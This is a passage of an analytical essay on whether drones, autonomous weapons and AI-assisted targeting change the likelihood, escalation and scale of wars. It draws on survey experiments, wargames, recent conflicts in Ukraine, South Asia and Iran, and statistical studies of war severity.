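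People expected more American casualties from the ground assault, but they did not think drones were more likely to succeed or less likely to kill civilians. This suggests the safety of American troops explains the difference in support. The wording may have contributed, since the drone version stated that no personnel would be at risk, but the same pattern appeared in another of the researchers' experiments that did not mention casualties.

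Support for using force was not clearly higher with drones than with crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke think this is because Americans are used to wars in which enemies rarely shoot down their pilots. A great power could shoot down many pilots, so drones might increase support more in a great-power war. But the drones of the time were slow and poorly defended, and a great power could have shot them down even more easily than crewed aircraft.

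In a further experiment, the American forces' mission was to attack al-Qaeda, destroy Yemeni missiles that threatened oil tankers, defend a friendly government against rebels, or stop the Yemeni army from massacring minorities. About 300 people read each combination of mission and weapon. People were more likely to approve of using drones than troops for every mission. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for the three missions that did not involve terrorism, and about half as large for attacking al-Qaeda.

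The safety of the troops therefore mattered less when people thought more was at stake. A ground assault on al-Qaeda was more popular than a drone strike for any of the other purposes. If this pattern holds, automation would add little support for a war that voters saw as vital to their security. It would add more support for intervening in a distant dispute that voters cared less about, and such a dispute could still bring two great powers into conflict.

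Critics also worry that drones tempt people into unnecessary wars. Walsh and Schulzke tested this by varying whether a peaceful solution was available. Drones did not make people more willing to attack when they could have avoided fighting. In the experiment on missions, between 20 and 40 per cent of people opposed even drone strikes, so removing the risk to soldiers did not eliminate opposition to war.

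The prospect of killing foreign civilians may also reduce voters' support for using force. Lawfare describes an earlier experiment by Walsh that compared a raid expected to cause about 25 American military casualties with a drone strike expected to kill civilians. The prospect of civilian deaths seemed to reduce support more. An automated army would do little to win over voters who care about civilian deaths unless it also killed fewer civilians.

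None of these experiments tested support for attacking a country that could destroy American cities in return. They also measured support only at the start of an operation, so they cannot show whether people would tolerate a longer war if machines did most of the fighting.

### From voters to leaders

A shift of a few percentage points in public support will rarely decide whether a country goes to war. Walsh and Schulzke doubt that it would stop a leader determined to fight, though it might matter to an undecided one. Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to voters. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public favoured it.

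Leaders may also react to drones more strongly than voters do. Studies reviewed by Walsh and Schulzke suggest that American officials overestimate how badly the public will take casualties. An official who wrongly believes that twenty deaths would end a mission might reject a ground assault that voters would have accepted, but approve the same attack with drones. In that case, drones would make force more likely even if they hardly changed public opinion.

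For fully autonomous weapons, the evidence is less direct. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, describes a 2015 experiment in the United States. Support for autonomous weapons was 61 per cent when they were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when they were described as being for attack and working no better. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we cannot tell how much of the 20-point difference was due to the soldiers' safety. The experiment also measured approval of the weapons, and someone could approve of a weapon without becoming more willing to start a war.

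Some people reject autonomous weapons whatever their benefits. In another 2015 survey cited in the same review, 71 per cent of respondents preferred their country to fight with remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, measures moral opposition separately from worries about accidents or escalation, for example by asking whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. A government that replaced its drone operators with AI might lose the support of people with strong moral objections, while saving few additional soldiers, because the operators were already far from the fighting.

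### When the enemy shoots down a machine

Drones could change the risk of a major war by changing what happens after a clash, as well as how often states use force. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

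Such cases differ in too many ways to prove much, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the choice in a controlled experiment. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, while the other three read that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. The teams had half an hour to recommend a response.

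All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes on Katunia. The four teams that lost a drone proposed no strikes and suggested diplomatic protests, economic sanctions, flying further from the border or making a show of force.

Seven teams is a very small sample, but chance alone would rarely produce such a clean split. If three of the teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment on military officers supported the same conclusion.

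The teams' discussions help explain the result. All three teams that lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's ability to attack again, and two talked about punishing it. None of the four teams that lost a drone raised either aim, but three of them worried about looking weak, which Lin-Greenberg had expected mainly from teams that lost people. One of those three threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again and planned to escort future drones with fighter jets. If those jets had crews, the next clash could kill Americans.

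Losing even an expensive drone may not provoke the response that a death would. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

Lin-Greenberg's results complicate the claim that risking fewer soldiers leads to bigger wars. He cites studies in which American presidents, national security officials and the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. If drones also make retaliation less likely, the overall effect depends on which change is larger. Suppose drones triple the number of shoot-downs. Retaliatory strikes would become less common overall if each shoot-down were a quarter as likely to lead to one, but more common if each were half as likely.

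The lower risk of retaliation could encourage more attacks on drones, because a state that expects little response has less reason to hold back. In a later book, which MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", giving states more ways to confront each other without starting a wider war. But he accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones to spare. His wargame covered only one loss and one response, and the teams did not play against a live opponent who could strike back.

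People also made every decision in his wargame, and they had time to discuss each one. An automated force might respond before anyone could show the same restraint. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report from the research organisation RAND, finds that deterrence used to depend largely on people understanding other people. Now a commander may also have to predict how an enemy's software will react, and that software may have to tell a warning from an attack. It might mistake a withdrawal meant to calm a crisis for preparation to strike, and so set off a flash war.

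Wong and colleagues suggest studying past cases in which autonomous systems mistakenly attacked friendly forces or civilians, and call for more wargames to test how new weapons might cause escalation. The danger is plausible, but we can't judge its size from Lin-Greenberg's wargame, because no machine in it could decide to retaliate.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, reports another set of games, run in early 2023, in which players faced a crisis with a great power that had advanced AI. The organisers randomly varied what players learned about how far the rival had built AI into its forces. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they generally tried to combine several kinds of pressure whatever the rival's AI could do. This is some evidence that uncertainty about a rival's AI would not by itself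 push people towards war. But the players were responding to a description of AI, and they might act differently in a real crisis once they saw what it could do.

### Nuclear threats that a machine would carry out

Automation could also affect a nuclear crisis by making threats easier to believe. If two countries can destroy each other, a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer would not hold back for fear of dying, so a leader who gave it control of the launch would find it harder to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

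Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and on members of the UK Parliament. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect that NATO has launched a missile or deployed strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the threat is real.

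The table shows how people's answers changed when the threat was automated.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacked | Up 12 points | Higher | No clear change |
| Willingness to attack despite the threat | Lower | No clear change | Down 9 points |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Higher | No clear change |

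Schwartz and Horowitz told people in the first survey that a computer would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later surveys in case it had exaggerated the effect. Each MP read both versions of the threat, in random order, because there were too few MPs to split into groups.

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for giving way to such an unusual threat.

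A more effective threat can still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose a country facing an ordinary threat has a 50 per cent chance of attacking anyway, and an attack has a 40 per cent chance of triggering a nuclear launch. The overall chance of a launch is then 20 per cent. If automating the threat reduces the chance of an attack by 9 percentage points, to 41 per cent, but raises the chance that an attack triggers a launch to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 25 per cent. Only the 9-point fall comes from the experiment with MPs, and the other figures are illustrative. With an ordinary threat, a leader who had been bluffing could still decide not to launch. An automated system might remove that chance, and it might also launch by mistake when nobody had attacked.

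The threat would also often fail. In the first public survey, between 42 and 47 per cent of people supported using missiles or strike aircraft despite the threat. A leader might automate a threat hoping never to carry it out, and the enemy might attack anyway.

Other governments might respond by arming themselves. An earlier version of the research, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), found that an automated nuclear threat made the British public more supportive of military spending, and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, than a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. But the published study found no such difference between an automated nuclear threat and one that Putin controlled. A leader already willing to make an explicit nuclear threat might therefore see little extra political downside in automating it.

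In War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs an automated system to deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz show how an invader might use the same technology to keep other countries from helping its victim. In a real crisis, though, the invader would have to convince those countries that it had switched the system on. If they thought it was bluffing, the invader would have risked an accidental nuclear war and gained nothing.

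## Current wars: what drones and AI targeting have changed so far

Three recent conflicts provide evidence of how some leaders have used new weapons, while surveys and wargames can only suggest how leaders would use them. Russia and Ukraine have used far more drones than were used in any earlier war. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, using AI to help find targets. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, attacked each other with drones and missiles for four days in May 2025.

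None of these wars was between great powers, and soldiers fought in all of them. They provide some evidence about whether machines have reduced deaths, whether limits on fighting have held, and how much governments let machines decide, but they can't show how two great powers would behave if their armies no longer needed people.

### Ukraine: more drones, but not fewer deaths

Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated in January 2026 that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) cites a count by Ukraine's General Staff of 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September, about 71 per cent of them by drones.

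Ukraine has an interest in reporting high Russian losses, and so do its soldiers, because their units earn points for hits confirmed on video and can exchange those points for drones and other equipment. But a NATO official quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) also puts Russian losses at about 50,000 dead and wounded a month since September.

The monthly figures are more informative than the totals. The table combines two counts by the Ukrainian defence ministry. The count of drone strikes on all kinds of targets is from UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026), and the count of drone casualties is from Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026).

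| Month in 2026 | Confirmed drone strikes | Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones |
|---|---|---|
| January | about 105,800 | almost 30,000 |
| March | about 157,200 | almost 34,000 |
| June | about 200,200 | 27,072 |
| August | about 252,500 | 29,554 |
| September | about 255,900 | 32,739 |

Between January and September, the number of drone strikes on Russian forces rose by about 140 per cent, while Russian casualties from them rose by about 9 per cent. Many strikes now hit warehouses, vehicles, air defences, ground robots and other machines. Russian soldiers may also have become better at hiding. Part of the fighting may therefore have shifted from people to equipment, but drones were still killing and wounding about as many Russians each month as before.

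Lidovky.cz reports that two independent Russian news outlets, Meduza and Mediazona, used leaked government statistics to identify about 490,000 Russian soldiers registered as dead by September 2026. After allowing for missing soldiers and delays in registration, the outlets estimate that more than 720,000 have died. The Kremlin rejects their findings.

Ukraine's defence ministry says drones save Ukrainian lives by making it hard for Russian troops to get close. This is plausible, since Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and would otherwise need more of them at the front. But drones have made the approach much more dangerous for Russian troops. They can strike up to 20 kilometres from the front line, so Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Drones also tend to hit soldiers in the upper body, where wounds are more often fatal, and Russia struggles to evacuate its wounded.

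Even if drones cause 70 per cent of casualties, artillery would have killed some of those soldiers if there had been no drones. Nobody knows how many, so we can't say whether drones have raised or lowered the total number of deaths. But a war with millions of drone strikes has still killed soldiers on a huge scale.

Ground robots have taken over some of the most dangerous work, such as carrying supplies, laying mines and collecting the wounded. A few have fought, but armies still rely mainly on infantry to hold ground. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 another brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. People were controlling those machines remotely and could recognise the surrender, so this does not show whether soldiers could safely surrender to weapons that chose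 their own targets.

The war also offers some support for the idea that machines make wars longer. The Latvian analysts think drones make small engagements more dynamic but reduce "the chance of either side making a strategic breakthrough". Without a breakthrough, a stalemate can last as long as both governments can find money, weapons and people. The analysts expect Western military and political support for Ukraine to matter more to the outcome than drones.

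Russia's losses also complicate the argument that casualties restrain governments. Its leaders have kept attacking while losing tens of thousands of soldiers a month, and the NATO official says they accept growing losses even as their gains shrink.

Russia still faces this constraint. It recruited about 415,000 soldiers in 2026 while losing about 455,000, the first time recruitment has not covered its losses. NATO thinks Russia is preparing for another possible round of conscription. The previous one, in 2022, drove hundreds of thousands of people to leave the country. Enough capable robots would let the Kremlin continue the war without that political risk.

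### Russia's nuclear threats

Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons since the start of its invasion of Ukraine. On the first day, President Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never experienced. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto higher alert. In September 2022, as his army retreated in north-eastern Ukraine, he promised to use every available means to defend Russian territory and said he was not bluffing.

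Putin then declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. American officials feared that he might use a tactical nuclear weapon if Russian forces there collapsed. In November Russia withdrew from Kherson, the capital of one of those regions, accepting a serious defeat on land it claimed as its own without using a nuclear weapon.

Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border among the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night. In June 2025 it used drones hidden in lorries to attack bases deep inside Russia, destroying bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

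In its attack on the bombers, Ukraine used cheap drones and risked few people to damage part of Russia's strategic nuclear forces. A great power might be tempted to use the same method, and its target might mistake the raid for the start of an attempt to disarm it. In this case, Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

Nearly five years without nuclear use is evidence that escalation is not automatic, but it does not show that the risk was small. If the war had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been none nine times out of ten. Russia also had reasons for restraint that might be absent in another war, since a nuclear strike could have brought NATO into the fighting and turned China and India against Russia.

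The threats may also have partly worked. The United States and its allies sent weapons but no combat troops, and they often hesitated over missiles that could reach deep into Russia. The war stayed limited largely because the great powers on either side did not fight each other directly, a restraint that would already be gone in a great-power war.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan is closer to a great-power war, because each side could have answered a nuclear attack with one of its own. It followed the murder of 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025. India blamed militants who it said were supported by Pakistan, and Pakistan denied involvement.

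On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as militant camps, and said it had avoided military bases. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, though the two governments dispute how many. Over the next two days both sides sent large numbers of drones across the border. India's military said Pakistan had used 300 to 400 in one night. India used the Harop, a relative of the radar-hunting Harpy, against Pakistani air defences.

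On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return. The Pakistani military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said that none was planned. That afternoon the officers in charge of military operations on each side spoke by telephone and agreed to stop fighting. President Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two countries had arranged it themselves.

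Drones gave both governments a way to hit back without sending pilots over enemy territory, which fits Lin-Greenberg's view that they add steps between peace and war. But those steps did not limit the fighting for long, and within about two days of the first drone attacks, the two countries were firing missiles at each other's air bases.

The conflict still ended quickly, and the two governments together acknowledged fewer than a hundred deaths on their own sides. Both could claim success, their commanders could reach each other, and their forces obeyed the order to stop. Automated weapons would not necessarily remove those conditions, but a faster exchange might have left less time for commanders to call each other. The ceasefire may also have come just before a much more dangerous step. Because the fighting stopped so early, we can learn little from it about how the two governments would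 have behaved if one had been losing badly.

### Iran: faster targeting without a quick victory

The war with Iran offers the best evidence so far about the use of AI to plan attacks. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that analyses satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. It included Anthropic's Claude, a language model (an AI system trained on text).

Before the first strikes on Iran, Maven proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post sources cited in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). It also helped assess the damage afterwards. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Guardian, reports that Palantir's software also recommends a weapon for each target and evaluates the legal case for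 striking it.

The American and Israeli attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). An Israeli missile killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and his son replaced him. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting.

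Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". AI can help find targets faster without making the enemy any more willing to accept the attacker's terms. In the bargaining model, the strikes should have helped each side learn how strong the other was, but they did not produce a settlement that both would keep.

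On the first day a strike also hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, next to an Iranian naval base. O'Connor gives a death toll of 156, including 120 children. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so how much AI contributed remains uncertain. People have made errors of this kind without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship in the Gulf shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Faster targeting may leave less time to catch such errors, particularly if reviewers have to check hundreds of strikes.

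The losses were very unequal. El Cronista's *23 US troops dead, 865 wounded* reports that enemy fire had killed 11 American service members by late 2026, and 12 more had died from accidents, illness and other causes. Estimates of deaths in Iran range from about 3,400 (UN) to 7,650 (the human rights group Hengaw). The war has also killed thousands of people in Lebanon.

The United States had far stronger air forces than Iran and could strike from a distance, as it had in earlier wars, so its low losses should not be credited to AI. Iran could still attack American troops stationed outside its territory. Its deadliest strike on them was a drone attack that killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on the war's second day. According to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), an Army investigation found that the drone had gone undetected.

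American support for the war kept falling despite low casualties. The war had raised fuel prices around the world, and both President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that it had probably contributed to their party's defeat in the November elections. Voters evidently care about more than their own soldiers' deaths, so an army of machines would not protect a government from every kind of opposition.

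But that opposition came after the war had started. The expectation of few American deaths may have made it easier to begin, as the experiments with drones would suggest. We can't know whether Trump would have ordered the attack if he had expected thousands of American deaths.

The war has not properly ended either. A two-week ceasefire in April was extended indefinitely, and on 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum intended to make it last. The ceasefire collapsed in early July after Iranian attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon has recorded more than half of its wounded since then.

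By early December the large-scale bombing had stopped, but CBS News' *Live Updates* describes a continuing confrontation. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, ships in the strait were still coming under attack, and Iran was refusing to reopen the strait unless the United States met seven conditions. Trump said he no longer needed a deal, but he was also discussing possible new Israeli strikes.

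This war seems to burden the United States, the stronger side, so little that it can leave the conflict unresolved. It is also far from total war. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the United States can tolerate a months-long blockade in a way it could not tolerate an exchange of missiles with China.

Iran has also threatened AI data centres, which an AI-dependent economy would need. Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026) quotes Iran's top security official as warning that it might attack American companies' centres in the region if the United States resumed military action.

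### What governments let machines decide

People made the main decisions in all three conflicts. Most drones in Ukraine have a human pilot. With some, the pilot chooses a target and software guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, so it can still hit if jamming cuts the signal. In the Iran campaign, AI recommended targets, but the Pentagon says its systems do not select or strike them autonomously.

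American policy allows autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

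A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's copy of a Bloomberg story. The Pentagon apparently had not published a new directive when the deadline passed in September.

A separate document on how American forces choose targets changed in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the document says that a human currently initiates each action but envisages systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, which is the competitive pressure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. This remains a plan for the future, and the document also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

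In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together work on autonomous and robotic systems from across the armed forces. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. It should be fully operational in October 2027, according to Kommersant's *Хегсет объявил о создании командования по развитию автономного оружия*.

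Russia seems to have gone at least as far in practice. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could use AI to find and choose its own targets. The claim comes from Russia's enemy and doesn't include how often or how well the drone does this. Russia has also opposed efforts at the United Nations to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons.

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is much less evidence about what its forces would do. The government has made "intelligentised" warfare an official goal, and at a parade in September 2025 it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, submarines and ground robots. Observers cannot tell from a parade how much those machines do without human control.

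China has called for a ban on some autonomous weapons, but the definition it proposed in 2022 is narrow. A weapon would have to meet several conditions to count as unacceptable, including that nobody can stop it after launch. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon that chose its own victims but had a working off-switch. However, a government would need such a switch to end an automated war.

Spending also suggests that armies are far from replacing people. Scharre noted in 2021 that AI research accounted for less than 1 per cent of the US defence budget, though that figure is old and leaves out much of the cost of drones and other equipment that use AI. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), he and his colleague Michael Depp said the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and giving lower priority to its use in nuclear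 forces.

Ukraine has added drones much faster than it has automated them. Mediafax reports that Ukraine's military procurement agency ordered four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025. If each drone still needs a pilot's attention, a shortage of trained pilots will eventually limit how many can fly at once. This gives both Ukraine and Russia a practical reason to let one person control many drones, and then to let the drones make more decisions themselves.

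## The statistical record: how large wars become and how they end

The war in Ukraine has killed more soldiers than almost any other war between states since the 1820s, but far fewer than the Second World War. The Correlates of War project, whose data most researchers in this field use, lists 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 soldiers each. Half of them killed fewer than about 8,000. The Second World War killed 16.6 million soldiers, roughly 2,100 times the median, and the two world wars together account for most of the soldiers killed in all 95.

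Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates it with people's heights. If heights followed the same kind of pattern with the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Knowing the height of the tallest person you had met so far would help little in predicting the tallest you might meet next. Likewise, the deadliest war on the list as of 1913 had killed a few hundred thousand soldiers, and the First World War then killed more than eight million.

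### Are large wars becoming rarer?

No war since 1945 has come close to the size of the world wars, and some scholars, most famously the psychologist Steven Pinker, see a lasting decline. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the calm could be due to chance. He kept the real start years of the 95 wars in his list but repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from that list.

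Nineteen large wars, each with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began between 1823 and 1939, but only five began between 1940 and 2003. About 62 per cent of simulated histories in which the risk of war stayed constant contained a stretch at least that peaceful. Clauset estimates that the calm would have to last roughly another century to be convincing evidence that the risk has changed. If it has not changed, the chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century.

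The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he split the record at different years and shuffled it thousands of times to see how big a difference chance alone would produce. States started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but he found no decline in how deadly wars were. Mershon Center's *What’s preventing the next world war?* (2019) gives his estimate that a war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has about a 1 per cent chance of becoming more intense than any international war of the past two centuries. With 50 wars per century, he estimates a 13 per cent chance that battle deaths in one of them will exceed 1 per cent of the world's population, or at least 70 million people.

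In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue that gaps in the data conceal a real decline in war. The Correlates of War list includes a war from the 19th or early 20th century only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes that period look more peaceful than it was. In a different dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they found that wars broke out much less often after 1950. They link the change to the Korean War, after which American and Soviet leaders managed their rivalry more carefully. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports a turning point even in the list that Clauset used.

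In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) accepted most of Braumoeller's analysis but saw hope in the seventeen years without a war between states since 2003, with the conflict in Ukraine as an arguable exception. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that period in 2022.

Both sides of this dispute accept that a few wars are far larger than the rest, so even a real decline would leave some chance of a huge one. If Spagat and colleagues are right, the decline depends partly on leaders' fear of escalation. A government that expected to lose little by fighting might be less afraid.

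### How a war becomes large

A war could become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time or grows more intense. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Growing intensity mattered most. In each extra year of a conflict, there was about a 10 per cent chance that the fighting would become twice as deadly, and a 1 per cent chance that it would become at least ten times as deadly. Falls of the same size were about equally likely.

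Unlike very large civil wars, very large interstate wars did not tend to die down. Clauset and colleagues suggest that states can keep escalating because they can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies. The evidence on interstate wars is thin, though, because only 18 lasted long enough to compare one year with the next.

A war's length was only weakly related to its number of deaths, so even if automation made wars longer, it would not necessarily make them much deadlier. More worryingly, fighting did not generally ease as wars went on. It should have eased if the two sides were simply learning each other's strength through battle, so Clauset and colleagues suggest that commitment problems may play a larger part.

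### Extrapolating to 8 billion deaths

Clauset found that a simple formula called a power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Under this formula, the chance that one of these wars reaches a size of at least *x* is:

(*x* / 7,061)^−(α − 1)

The exponent α is about 1.53, which means that a war that has reached any given size has about a 30 per cent chance of ending up at least ten times larger. Six tenfold increases would take a war from 7,061 deaths to about 7 billion. Under the formula, a war that has reached 7,061 deaths has a 0.06 per cent chance, or about 1 in 1,600, of killing at least 8 billion people, roughly the world's population.

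About 28 wars per century passed the 7,061 mark, so the chance of a war this large would be about 1.7 per cent per century. *How bad could a war get?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a similar estimate of about 1.2 per cent by 2100, based on Braumoeller's figures. The agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because both calculations fit the same kind of curve to much the same wars.

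Small changes in the assumptions also change the answer a lot. The second and third rows below shift the exponent by its margin of error, 0.07. The last row uses a ratio of four total deaths for every soldier killed in battle, roughly the ratio in the Second World War.

| Assumption | Chance that a war above 7,061 battle deaths kills 8 billion people |
|---|---|
| Exponent of 1.53 | 0.06% |
| Exponent of 1.46 | 0.16% |
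| Exponent of 1.60 | 0.02% |
| Exponent of 1.53, four deaths for each battle death | 0.13% |

The choice of curve matters far more. *How bad could a war get?* reports that the few studies that tried other curves found some that fitted the data about as well as a power law. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a reply to this kind of extrapolation, analyzes the share of humanity killed by war each year. Its preferred curve gives a chance of extinction of about 1 in 15 trillion per year, while a power law fitted to the same data gives about 1 in 8,000. We can't determine from past wars which curve is right, because 8 billion deaths is about 480 times the battle deaths of the largest war so far.

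The formula also gives impossible results if taken literally. It describes soldiers killed in battle, and no war could make everyone a soldier. Yet it gives a 0.02 per cent chance of 80 billion deaths, ten times the number of people alive. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a book by Nassim Taleb, avoids this by setting an upper limit on war deaths and using a power law only below it. But a limit equal to the world's population would not show whether a war could come close to it.

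Arden Koehler, quoted in *How bad could a war get?*, objects that a war would be unlikely to continue once it had killed 90 per cent of the population. Other researchers have suggested that public pressure to stop grows as a war draws in more people, and that a very large war becomes too complicated to run. The essay describes neither suggestion as fully convincing and argues that modern weapons have removed any technological limit on the size of a war. Even so, people would need a reason to keep fighting, unless the destruction continued without them.

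None of the 95 wars included a nuclear exchange. The American bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed mostly civilians, so they barely affect the count of battle deaths. Nuclear weapons could make a war much deadlier than any curve based on earlier wars would suggest, but fear of them could also prevent the war. The 0.06 per cent figure is therefore no substitute for a forecast of nuclear war.

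### How wars have ended

All 95 wars ended, and the longest lasted 11 years. Clauset's 2019 chapter reports that 79 per cent ended within two years, although his later paper with Walter and others puts the share at about half.

If every war had the same chance of never ending, 95 endings in a row would make a chance above about 3 per cent unlikely. But the record could not include a war that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to compile it.

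Clauset and colleagues cite research showing that interstate wars are far more likely than civil wars to end in a negotiated peace. Great powers have fought each other in about ten wars since 1823, and seven of those ended in agreements between governments that had both survived:

- the Crimean War
- France's war with Austria in 1859
- Prussia's war with Austria in 1866
- the Russo-Japanese War
- two border wars between Japan and the Soviet Union, in 1938 and 1939
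- the Korean War, in which China fought the United States

In the Franco-Prussian War, Prussia captured the French emperor, and a new republican government made peace. Only the two world wars went on until the main losing governments had collapsed or surrendered. Compromise failed in these two largest wars, but two cases are too few to show that it always fails in a large enough war.

### Paraguay and Japan

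Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870, and may have come closer to annihilation than any other country on the list. *How bad could a war get?* calls it plausible that more than half of Paraguay's population died. Historians' estimates range from under 20 per cent to over 60 per cent. Hunger and disease caused most of the deaths.

The three allies had agreed to fight until they removed Paraguay's dictator, Francisco Solano López, so he had little to gain by surrendering. He executed hundreds of people he suspected of plotting against him. After losing his capital in January 1869, he fought on for more than a year with an army that included children. The war ended in March 1870, when Brazilian soldiers killed him and defeated his last few hundred followers.

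The Paraguayan War is strong evidence that public pressure does not always stop a war before it destroys a country. But the winners had no interest in killing the survivors. They took territory and left a Paraguayan state in place, partly because neither Brazil nor Argentina wanted the other to absorb it.

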